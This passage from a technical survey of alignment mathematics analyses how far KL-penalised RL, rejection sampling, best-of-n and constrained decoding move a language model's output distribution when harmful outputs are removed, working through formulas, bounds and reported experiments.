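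None of this affects a yes-or-no harm penalty. Its rewards are bounded, and because they take only two values, both kinds of constraint lead to the same two-group reweighting. Heavy tails matter for learned reward models, but it is unclear how often those models have them. Zhang and colleagues note that common open-source reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, and for one set of experiments they had to create the heavy tails themselves.

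### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the square-root limit with an equation that needs no assumption about the tails. They prove that the optimally trained model gains exactly

gain = β · [KL(Q_β‖P) + KL(P‖Q_β)]

The proof starts from r(y) = β ln(Q_β(y)/P(y)) + β ln Z. Averaging r(y) under Q_β gives β · KL(Q_β‖P) + β ln Z. Averaging it under P gives −β · KL(P‖Q_β) + β ln Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the β ln Z terms.

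We can check this with the earlier example, where p = 0.5 and q = 0.001. KL(Q_β‖P) is 0.685 and KL(P‖Q_β) is 2.761, which add up to 3.446. Multiplying by β = c/6.907 gives 0.499c, which equals c(p − q), the reduction in expected harm. The square-root limit for the same KL(Q_β‖P) is 0.585c, about 17% above the actual reduction.

The formula holds only for the optimal model. Any other model with the same KL gains at most as much. To find the minimum KL for a target gain, a developer can vary β until Q_β reaches that gain and then compute KL(Q_β‖P). This minimization is Csiszar's information projection again, with a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no label.

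Both KL terms involve Q_β, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the base model. Tilting gives each response the weight w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which averages 1 under P. The average of any score s under Q_β is the average of s · w under P, so the change in that score is

gain in s = Cov_P(s, w)

Setting s = r gives the gain in the reward itself. In the example, the weight is 0.002 for harmful responses and 1.998 for harmless ones. The covariance is 0.5 · 0.5 · 1.996 · c = 0.499c, as before.

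A developer can therefore estimate the limit without training anything. The developer draws n responses per prompt from the base model, scores them and computes their average reward twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by exp(r/β). The difference between the two averages estimates the gain. Dividing the weighted average by β and subtracting the logarithm of the estimated Z gives an estimate of the KL. The error in both estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the experiments, about 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more because a few high-scoring responses then carry most of the weight.

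### How close do real methods come?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with four methods on two tasks. The safety task tested the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The other was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with the smaller Pythia-1B. They estimated each limit from 10,000 base-model responses per prompt.

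Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, while the other three methods train it:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and reinforces responses that beat the prediction.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several responses to the same prompt instead, so it does not need the second network.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns straight from human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

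The table gives each method's highest reward gain across all the training settings tried, within the KL range of the estimated limit.

| Method | BeaverTails gain | Share of limit | TL;DR gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
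| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

At every KL, best-of-n stayed on or near the limit and the three training methods fell below it. Repeating the GRPO and PPO runs with five random seeds gave similar results on BeaverTails and somewhat more varied results on TL;DR. The ranking of GRPO and PPO is less certain than their distance from the limit, because GRPO reached the higher peak reward on both tasks but PPO had the larger area under its reward–KL curve for every seed.

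At the largest KL values, best-of-n and the estimated limit agree partly because of how the limit is estimated. The KL estimate from n samples cannot exceed ln n, which is 9.21 nats for 10,000 samples, and the BeaverTails curve ends at 9.14. At that point, almost all the weight falls on the top-scoring response of each 10,000, so the estimated limit is close to best-of-10,000. The agreement at smaller KL values is stronger evidence. Small samples also make the estimated limit too low, so the training methods may be even further from the true limit than they appear in the table.

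When a trained model Q falls short of the limit, part of its divergence from P adds no reward. Csiszár's version of Pythagoras' theorem splits KL(Q‖P) into KL(Q_β‖P), where Q_β is the tilted model with the same average reward, and KL(Q‖Q_β), which is the part that adds no reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training may use too few responses per prompt, or that the reward scores may be poorly calibrated, but they leave the cause of the shortfall open. Best-of-n is not an easy replacement, because it needed almost 10,000 responses per prompt to get close to the limit at high KL.

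The gains are also measured by the reward model's score, not by how often the models still gave harmful answers. A reward model can be wrong about which responses are safe.

### When nearly every sample is harmful

For a model that is harmful 99.9% of the time, the tilted optimum still exists, but training may never find it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trace the problem to the way GRPO learns. For each prompt, it samples a group of G responses and subtracts the group's average reward from each score. If all the responses are harmful and earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the reward gives the model no direction. The chance that a group contains both harmful and harmless responses is

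1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, this is 99% when p = 0.5, 57% when p = 0.9, 8% when p = 0.99 and 0.8% when p = 0.999. In the last case, only about one group in 125 provides any training signal about safety. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so learning slows just as much when the harm rate falls to 0.001. The slowdown matters less there because the model is already nearly safe.

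Chen and colleagues found that half of their eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. The model could still change on those prompts, because GRPO often includes a bonus for varied output as well as the KL penalty. They prove that when every response within reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, these two terms favour a flatter version of the base model's distribution. Suppose a model has two responses, both harmful, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the bonus and the penalty have equal weight, the optimum is about 0.67 and 0.33. The model has moved 0.049 nats and is exactly as harmful as before. In their experiments, the unsafe responses to difficult prompts became more varied during training but remained common.

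GRPO's results differed widely between models. On HarmBench, it cut the share of harmful responses from 52% to 19% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, but only from 35% to 28% for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-4B, the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT rose from 8% to 32%.

Chen and colleagues then added safe example responses, which give the model something to imitate even when all its own samples are unsafe. They also filtered out less informative samples, changed the rewards and applied an extra KL penalty on benign prompts only. With all these changes, Qwen3-8B's rate on HarmBench fell to 4%. The two-outcome formula gives a minimum of 0.012 nats for GRPO's result on this model and 0.29 nats for the improved method's. Neither is large for ordinary training, so the distance itself probably did not limit GRPO. The safe examples seem to have mattered most for finding safe responses. Adding them to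 GRPO with filtering raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24% to 50%.

### When the code does not match the formula

Training can also miss the optimum because the software applies a different penalty from the intended one. The software estimates the KL divergence from samples. Shah and colleagues show that an estimate that is right on average can still push the model in the wrong direction, depending on where the software uses it.

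The simplest estimate of the KL is the average log ratio ln(Q(y)/P(y)). Subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found the same problem when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on maths problems. The faulty version had the highest KL for a given reward, whatever the value of β, while working versions reached the same reward at a lower KL when β was larger.

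GRPO usually adds a different, less noisy estimate to the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient of this estimate is also biased. By their formula, it works out to the gradient of KL(P‖Q) at each token, whereas the objective uses KL(Q‖P). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* suggests that the choice makes little difference while the model stays close to its starting point, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

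The choice of KL direction matters more for removing harm, because KL(P‖Q) grows without limit as the harm rate approaches zero. Suppose a single token determines whether a model's response is harmful, with p = 0.5 and c/β = 6.9. A penalty on KL(Q‖P) reduces the harm rate to 0.1%, while the same penalty on KL(P‖Q) reduces it only to about 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with different versions of the penalty. The correct version gave better results on maths and on science questions outside the training data. Two of the three biased versions made training unstable or caused it to collapse, but the third, GRPO's usual version, remained stable. Some developers have since corrected their estimates. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reweights each sampled token to remove the bias, and reports that this helped training converge stably.

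### How far does current training move a model?

Measured KL values are often several nats. The comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues covered up to 9.14 nats on BeaverTails and 7.96 on TL;DR, although some training runs levelled off earlier. GPT-2 shifted 6.76 nats towards positive film reviews. All three figures exceed the 4.61 nats that would be enough to remove all harmful output from a model that is harmful 99% of the time. The extra distance may bring other improvements, such as better style, that a comparison based on harm does not measure.

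Recent penalty weights do little to prevent such large moves. *Euston* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a β of 0.001. Taken literally, this objective gives a c/β of 1,000, when 6.9 would be enough to cut errors from 50% to 0.1%. The penalty for moving 100 nats is only 0.1, a fifth of the reward the model gains by going from 50% to 100% accuracy. *Euston* acknowledges that the low weight lets the model move a long way, and therefore treats tests of the model's general abilities as essential.

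*Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) keeps a KL penalty with β = 0.01. If good and bad answers differ in reward by c = 1, then c/β = 100, still far above 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* varies the penalty's strength by subject and reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. *UloRL* (2025) follows the same approach for very long outputs. *Olmo 3* (2025) also omits the KL term, and reports that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model moved gradually further from the starting model during training. These systems still use clipping, which limits how much the model learns from a token whose probability has already changed a lot since the last round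 of sampling, but does not limit the total distance from the base model.

These examples come mostly from training on reasoning, where a program can check the answers, and may not reflect how companies train for safety. But removing the KL penalty changes which models are optimal. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum for a yes-or-no harm penalty approaches the safe-conditioned distribution S, which is the harmless model closest to the base model. At β = 0, every harmless model earns the same reward, so the objective no longer favours the closest one. In the locked-house example, training without the KL penalty could end at S or at the model that always refuses, which is about ten times as far from the base model as S is.

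## How far do rejection sampling and best-of-n move the distribution?

With a perfect safety check, a system can sample from the safe-conditioned distribution S without any training. It draws a response from the base model, returns it if it passes the check, and otherwise discards it and draws again. This method, called rejection sampling, moves the output distribution the minimum distance needed to remove the harm. It takes extra computation because the system has to generate every response it discards.

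### Drawing until a response passes

The system returns a harmless response y on draw t if the first t − 1 draws are harmful and the next one is y. This has probability p^(t−1) · P(y). Adding up over every possible t gives

Q(y) = P(y) · (1 + p + p² + …) = P(y)/(1 − p)

which is S(y). The KL divergence from the base model is therefore −ln(1 − p), the minimum for any harmless model.

Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so the average number of draws is

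1/(1 − p) = exp(minimum KL)

A system needs 1.25 draws on average in the locked-house example, 2 when half the responses are harmful, and 100 when 99% are. Each extra nat multiplies the average number of draws by about 2.7.

Kim and colleagues worked with two constraints that base models rarely meet. The word "amazing" appeared in 0.23% of the short texts that Gemma-2B generated, so rejection sampling needs about 435 draws per text, and S is 6.07 nats from the base model. Of GPT-2's stories with a sad opening, 0.5% ended happily, so rejection sampling needs 200 draws per story, and S is 5.30 nats from the base model.

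To save draws, Kim and colleagues first train a model A to imitate S, then apply the check to A's responses. The final output Q always meets the constraint but is no longer exactly S. They prove that

KL(S‖A) = KL(S‖Q) − ln(acceptance rate of A)

A's distance from S thus splits into distortion of the output and extra draws, and bringing A closer to S lowers the upper bound on both. In the "amazing" test, the best version still distorted the output by 0.633 nats.

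A developer can estimate how far the filter moves the model by counting draws, without access to the model's probabilities. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the system accepts its Mth draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the KL divergence. The term 1/i enters the sum only if the first i draws all fail, which has probability p^i, where p is the probability that a single draw fails. The expected sum is therefore the sum of p^i/i over all i, which equals −ln(1 − p), the KL divergence.

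The exponential link between draws and KL holds for S because S(y)/P(y) is the same for every response that S can produce. For any other target Q, the system accepts a response y drawn from P with probability Q(y)/(M · P(y)), where M is at least as large as every ratio Q(y)/P(y). *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes this classical procedure, which reproduces Q exactly. The acceptance rate is 1/M, so the average number of draws is M, and the smallest possible M is the exponential of the max-divergence. Sampling the tuned model in the locked-house example this way would take 2.8 draws on average, although the exponential of its KL is only 1.27.

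### When the system may give up

A deployed system needs a limit on the number of draws. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, analyse a system that makes up to T draws and abstains if none of them passes. With a perfect check, their formulas become:

- The system returns each harmless response y with probability P(y) · (1 − p^T)/(1 − p).
- It abstains with probability p^T.
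- It makes (1 − p^T)/(1 − p) draws on average.

For p = 0.99 and T = 10, the system abstains 90% of the time. Reducing abstentions below 1% requires a cap of 459 draws, although the system then makes only about 99 draws on average.

The effect on distance depends on what the system outputs when it abstains. If the base model could never have produced that message, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, but TV is still p, the minimum, because only the harmful responses have lost probability. If the message is a refusal that the base model already gives, KL stays finite. In the locked-house example, answering "Sorry, I can't help" after three rejected draws raises the share of refusals from 12.5% under S to 13.2%, which puts KL only 0.0002 nats above its minimum. KL increases more when the system abstains often. With p = 0.99, T = 10 and refusals making up half of the harmless responses, it rises from the minimum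 of 4.61 nats to 5.11.

Emde and colleagues want the cap for another reason. Their system keeps a chatbot on one subject, such as medicine, and must withstand prompts designed to lead it astray. It compares the main model's probability for a response with that of a small guide model, which has seen only on-topic text and never sees the prompt. A response of N tokens passes only if the main model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, for a chosen threshold k. Whatever the prompt, the system then returns any given response y with probability at most

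T · 2^(kN) · (guide's probability of y)

A prompt that makes the main model very likely to write some off-topic text also makes that text fail the check. The factor T appears because each draw is another chance for the text to pass. A higher cap on draws therefore means fewer abstentions but a weaker guarantee.

### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n always makes n draws, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, breaking ties at random. To find its distance from the base model, suppose first that the score is continuous, so ties never occur. Each response has a rank u, the share of the base model's responses that score lower. Under the base model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. All n draws rank below u with probability u^n, so the rank of the best one has density n · u^(n−1).

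The base density is 1, so this is also the ratio Q(y)/P(y) for a response of rank u. Its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under best-of-n, the average of ln u is

∫₀¹ ln u · n · u^(n−1) du = −1/n

and therefore

KL(Q‖P) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The same density gives the other measures. The ratio passes 1 at u = n^(−1/(n−1)), and TV is the extra probability that best-of-n gives to ranks above that point. Mroueh derives all of these expressions except the last.

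| Measure | Continuous score | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | (1 − 1/n) · n^(−1/(n−1)) | 0.472 | 0.779 | 0.945 |
| KL(Q‖P) | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.636 | 1.84 | 3.62 |
| KL(P‖Q) | n − 1 − ln n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 94.4 |
| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 49.3 |
| Rényi, order α | ln[n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1)]/(α − 1) | 0.827 (α = 2) | 2.11 (α = 2) | 3.92 (α = 2) |
| Max-divergence | ln n | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.61 |

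KL(Q‖P) grows only with the logarithm of n, while KL(P‖Q) grows almost in proportion to n because best-of-n hardly ever returns a low-ranked response.

Whether best-of-n or rejection sampling is better depends on the goal. Beirami and colleagues compare them by win rate, the chance that the chosen response outscores a fresh draw from the base model. With a continuous score, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1). Rejection sampling that accepts only the top share w of responses has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/w). Accepting the top quarter takes four draws on average, moves the distribution 1.39 nats and wins 87.5% of the time. Best-of-10 moves it almost the same distance, 1.40 nats, and wins 90.9% of the time, but needs ten draws. Best-of-10 also returns a response from the bottom three quarters about 6% of the time, which this form of rejection sampling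 never does. If those responses are the harmful ones, rejection sampling is the better choice despite its lower win rate.

### The formula is only an upper bound

For several years, researchers took ln n − (n − 1)/n to be the exact KL divergence of any best-of-n system. Beirami and colleagues cite six papers that did so, the earliest from 2020, and disprove the claim with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 2^(−n), so as n increases, its KL divergence approaches ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats and never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit.

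The formula is an upper bound because of the data-processing inequality. We can lay the responses along the interval from 0 to 1 in order of score, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. Drawing a uniform number and choosing the response whose stretch contains it reproduces the base model, and doing the same with the largest of n uniform numbers reproduces best-of-n. The formula measures the distance between the distributions of these two numbers. Converting numbers to responses groups together all the numbers in each stretch, and grouping cannot increase the distance. Mroueh gives a proof of this type with exponential random variables in place of uniform ones, and extends it to tied scores and infinite sets of responses. The argument works for every measure in the table, so all the expressions there are upper bounds in general. Equality holds when the scores are continuous and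 no two responses share one.

A language model's responses are discrete, so its scores are never truly continuous, but the formula's error may still be tiny. If no two responses have the same score, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1) times the chance that two draws from the base model are identical. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula fails when the top-scoring response is likely to appear repeatedly among the n draws. When Beirami and colleagues ran Gemma 9B on a handful of prompts, the formula was loose even at n of about 20 for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

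They also propose a better estimate, which uses the base model's probability ε for the response that best-of-n returns. Let m = (1 − ε)^n, the chance that this response is missing from n fresh draws. The estimate is

m · [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − m) · ln[(1 − m)/ε]

The estimate is close to the old formula when n · ε is small, and close to ln(1/ε), the KL of always giving one particular answer, when n · ε is large. It never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate is an upper bound on the true KL if ε is the probability of the highest-scoring response. If ε is the probability of the response actually returned, they conjecture that the estimate is an upper bound on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests support this.

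One of their examples has five outputs, the best with a probability of one in 10,000 and the others equally likely. Best-of-100 rarely samples the best output, so its KL is about 1.41 nats, close to the ln 4 nats for always returning the second best. The formula gives 3.62 nats. At n = 100,000, best-of-n almost always samples the best output, and the KL rises to 9.21 nats. The estimate tracks the KL on average but is noisy at intermediate n, because it depends heavily on whether the best output was sampled.

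The correction makes best-of-n look better, because earlier studies plotted reward against a KL that was too high. The true trade-off is at least as good as they reported. Papers from 2026 treat the formula as an inequality. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses it that way to connect best-of-n with KL-constrained training, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses it as an upper limit on what selection can do with a limited number of samples. The latter adds that best-of-n can only return what the base model has already produced. No response can become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. If one response in a million exploits a flaw in the score, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000 times.

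*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) later refined the bound for soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n draws at random with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). As n grows, the output of soft best-of-n approaches the tilted model Q_β, and as β approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and R, its KL divergence from the base model is at most ln[n/(1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/β))]. This bound levels off at R/β as n grows, but it does not account for how common high-reward responses are under the base model.

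Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, replace it with a quantity that any developer can compute from samples. If the n draws have selection probabilities λ₁ to λₙ, the average of Σ λᵢ ln(n · λᵢ) over many batches is an upper bound on the KL. This average exceeds the KL of Q_β by less than ln 2 for any n, and a numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. They also prove that soft best-of-n never moves further from the base model than Q_β does. They tested the bounds on a model with eight outputs, where they could compute the exact KL. Their bound stayed close to the exact KL whether the reward favoured common or rare outputs, while Aminian and colleagues' bound was the same in both cases.

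### Best-of-n with a yes-or-no score

Safety checks often give only a verdict, and then the formula can be far too high even if every response is extremely unlikely, because so many responses have the same score. Suppose the score is 1 for harmless responses and 0 for harmful ones. Best-of-n returns a harmful response only if all n draws are harmful, so the harm rate is

q = p^n

Breaking ties at random keeps responses in their original proportions within the harmless group and within the harmful group. The output distribution is therefore Q\*, the closest model with that harm rate, and its KL divergence is the minimum, kl(p^n, p).

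| n | Formula | q from p = 0.5 | KL | q from p = 0.99 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.063 | 0.459 | 0.961 | 0.025 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.00002 | 0.693 | 0.851 | 0.272 |
| 100 | 3.62 | below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.693 | 0.366 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.693 | 0.00004 | 4.60 |

When half of the responses are harmful (p = 0.5) and n = 16, best-of-n moves the output distribution by about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. More draws lower the harm rate further but barely move the distribution, because removing the harm entirely takes only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. When 99% of responses are harmful, 16 draws reduce the harm only a little, and the KL is small because the distribution has hardly changed.

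Making all n draws is unnecessary when the score is yes-or-no. A system that stops at the first harmless response, and returns its last draw if none is harmless, has exactly the same output distribution. For p = 0.5 and n = 16, it makes about 2 draws on average instead of 16.

With a graded score, best-of-16 can move the model the full 1.84 nats given by the formula. If a continuous score ranks every harmless response above every harmful one and also ranks the harmless ones by style, best-of-16 still cuts the harm rate from 0.5 to 0.00002. The extra 1.14 nats come almost entirely from favouring some harmless responses over others, which may be worth having but doesn't make the model safer.

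### Selected answers as training targets

Many developers use best-of-n to collect training data, then teach the model to produce the selected answers directly. Rao and colleagues use their bound for rarely solved maths problems to argue that heavy selection sets training targets far from the model's current distribution. They examine training that pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and teaches the model to prefer the correct one. A problem yields a pair only if at least one attempt succeeds, so raising the limit from 2 attempts to 16 brings in harder problems, which require moving the distribution further.

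The distance comes from the difficulty of the problem, though, not from the number of draws itself. When the success rate is 1/16, best-of-16 finds a correct answer 64% of the time and moves the distribution 1.16 nats. When the success rate is 1/2, the same 16 draws move it only 0.69 nats, and allowing 1,000 draws would move it no further.

Rao and colleagues support their argument with measurements on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. After training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.0031 when they selected from 2 attempts and 0.0071 when they selected from 16. The increase fits their argument, but the values are too small to test the bound. Selecting from 2 attempts raised Llama's accuracy from 29.0% to 36.5%, which requires a divergence of at least 0.013 nats on average by the two-outcome formula. The reported figures may be per-token averages, or divergences from the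 previous round of training instead of the original model.

It is also unclear whether distant targets did any harm. Rao and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs in every case, and accuracy was 21.3% when they selected from 2 attempts and 21.4% when they selected from 16. Their method of correcting failed attempts reached 21.9%.

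## Why can constrained decoding move a model further than it must?

Constrained decoding rules out forbidden text while the model writes, so it doesn't have to discard whole responses as rejection sampling does. It usually works by token masking. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed response, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Developers mostly use masking to force output into a data format such as JSON, but it can also ban words or phrases. Every finished response is allowed, but the output distribution is usually not the safe-conditioned distribution S, and its KL divergence from the base model can exceed the minimum by any amount.

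### What each masked step costs

Let αₜ be the allowed mass at step t, which is the total probability that the base model gives to the tokens that survive the mask. Masking divides each surviving token's probability by αₜ, so a whole response has probability

Q(y) = P(y) / (α₁ · α₂ · … · α_N)

Taking the logarithm of Q(y)/P(y) and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q‖P) = average over Q's responses of Σₜ −ln αₜ

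Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this sum the "projection tax", after information projection. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives the single-step version, in which the KL divergence of any distribution over the allowed tokens from the base model equals −ln αₜ plus its KL divergence from the masked distribution. Masking is therefore the smallest possible change at each step.

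Making the smallest possible change at each token may not produce the smallest change overall. In the locked-house example, the base model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and follows it with lock-picking instructions in a third of those cases. Masking leaves the first token's probabilities unchanged and removes the instructions after "Sure", so the model recommends a locksmith 60% of the time. This moves the model 0.6 · ln 1.5 = 0.243 nats, compared with the minimum of 0.223. S opens with "Sure" only 50% of the time, which adds 0.020 nats at the first token but saves 0.041 later, because the model less often reaches the point where the instructions must be removed.

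To make this saving, a sampler has to look ahead. Let s(prefix) be the probability that the base model, continuing from that prefix, ends up with an allowed response. Then

S(token | prefix) = P(token | prefix) · s(prefix + token) / s(prefix)

Özgü, Wu and colleagues derive this correction from Bayes' rule in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026). Masking uses only whether s is above zero. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on the word "malaria". S makes the model less likely to start a sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something, while masking lets it start that sentence as often as before and then forces a different ending.

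Masking and S agree exactly when the product of the allowed masses is the same for every allowed response, since S divides the probability of every allowed response by the same number, 1 − p. For example, if a banned token has a probability of 1% at every position of a 500-token response, masking moves the model by 5.03 nats, which is also the minimum. Avoidable movement comes from differences in the product between allowed responses, so a low allowed mass is not a sign of it.

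Reddy and colleagues argue that low allowed mass explains why models often give wrong answers when forced to write JSON. In their example, every allowed response starts with the same fixed characters, so forcing those characters doesn't change the answers' relative probabilities, and S would give nearly the same wrong answers. Their remedy is to let the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the JSON with the draft in view. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 15.2% to 39.0%. The draft helps by changing the distribution the mask acts on, and it doesn't bring the output closer to the original model's S.

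Masking always reaches the minimum in total variation, provided the model eventually finishes its response. At each step, masking divides the probabilities of the allowed tokens by their total, which is at most 1. No allowed response therefore becomes less likely, and the total variation distance from the base model is exactly p. Masking can exceed the minimum only in measures that depend on how much more likely particular responses become.

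### A two-token example

Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, construct a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B. The constraint forbids only BB. In the version below, the model starts with B half the time, and after B it writes A with probability 0.001.

| Response | Base model P | Masked Q | Safe-conditioned S |
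|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4995 |
| BA | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| BB | 0.4995 | 0 | 0 |

The mask permits B as the first token because BA is allowed. After B, it permits only A. As a result, BA, which the base model produces once in 2,000 attempts, now appears half the time. The KL divergence is 0.5 · ln 1,000 = 3.45 nats, while the minimum is −ln 0.5005 = 0.69.

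The gap between masking and the minimum has no upper limit. If the chance of A after B is ε, masking moves the distribution by 0.5 · ln(1/ε) nats. This is 6.9 nats when ε is one in a million, and each further thousandfold drop in ε adds 3.45, but the minimum never exceeds ln 2. At ε = 0, the mask blocks B at the first step and the shift drops to the minimum. Masking is therefore at its worst when a branch is almost, but not completely, closed. Safety rules could easily produce such branches, since a model can complete nearly any opening safely by turning it into a refusal, even if it hardly ever does.

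Ye and colleagues measure the bias in the other direction, as KL(S‖Q), which is 0.685 nats here. S(y)/Q(y) is the product of the allowed masses divided by 1 − p, so KL(S‖Q) cannot exceed −ln(1 − p). They prove that for any given probability of forbidden output, some model and constraint have a bias close to this limit. They conclude that the bias is universal, but their proof constructs only one bad case for each probability, and the 1% ban above has no bias.

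Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, found the same pattern in real code. They asked a model to complete a PyTorch call that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in the version they used, but its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank`, does. The mask allowed "matrix" because other functions begin that way, then blocked "rank", which had a 99.59% probability of coming next. The probability of the unrelated function `matrix_power` rose from 0.20% to 57.70%. That function alone contributes 3.3 nats to KL(Q‖P), and no other allowed response can offset it. The minimum divergence was at most 1.65 nats, because the valid second choice had a probability of 19.21% before masking.

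### Some targets have no efficient token-by-token model

The ideal correction needs s(prefix), but computing it by adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations is not feasible. Kim and colleagues prove that, in some cases, no efficient model can produce the right next-token probabilities, even by a method that avoids this sum.

Their theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, a standard conjecture in computer science (this P is a class of problems, not the base model). If the conjecture is true, there are problems for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, but no fast method can always tell whether a solution exists. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Under this assumption, some combination of a fast base model and a fast yes-or-no check gives a distribution S that no fast token-by-token model has.

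The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A puzzle is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" and "not x₁ or not x₃". Setting the three variables to true, true and false satisfies both conditions, while false, true and false breaks the first. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The base model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and gives every such combination a positive probability, whether or not the solution is right.
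2. The check accepts a response if the solution satisfies every condition, which takes little time to verify.
3. S therefore writes only puzzles that have a solution, each followed by a correct one.
4. Suppose a fast token-by-token model had the same distribution as S. Anyone could feed it a puzzle and multiply its next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if the puzzle has a solution and zero if it has none.
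5. This would be a fast way to decide every 3SAT puzzle, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

The argument also rules out fast exact masking for this constraint. Computing the mask after the puzzle requires deciding whether any allowed ending exists, which is the same problem.

The theorem is a worst-case result, which proves that hard combinations of model and constraint exist but gives no reason to think that a typical safety rule creates one. Some cases are easy. If a response must start with certain words, the base model can continue from them. If the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few, standard methods can compute S exactly for a banned or required word. For neural language models, Kim and colleagues know of no exact method even for a single banned word and doubt that one exists, but they haven't proved this.

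The theorem also covers only exact matching, because its proof depends on the difference between zero and a tiny positive probability. It doesn't exclude a fast model that gives unsolvable puzzles a total probability of one in a billion. Rejection sampling can also still sample from S whenever allowed responses exist, although it may need a great many draws. It produces solved puzzles but can't tell whether a particular puzzle has a solution.

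### Approximate first, then check

Kim and colleagues call the method introduced earlier GUARD. A model A learns to imitate S, and a check then rejects A's forbidden responses. Their second theorem splits KL(S‖A) into KL(S‖Q), the distortion of the final output Q, and −ln a, the contribution from extra draws, where a is the share of A's responses that pass the check. Every allowed response y satisfies A(y) = a · Q(y), so ln(S(y)/A(y)) = ln(S(y)/Q(y)) − ln a, and averaging over S gives the theorem. If A is the untrained base model, the distortion is zero and the whole divergence comes from extra draws.

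They compared three ways of obtaining A, first on the task of getting Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing". The simplest was a prompt asking for the word. Many responses passed, but they were far from S. The word clustered near the start, and the texts were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.488 versus 0.365 for S. The second way was to fine-tune on base-model texts that passed the check. Only 0.23% passed, so a budget of 800,000 samples yielded about 1,800 training texts, and progress stalled.

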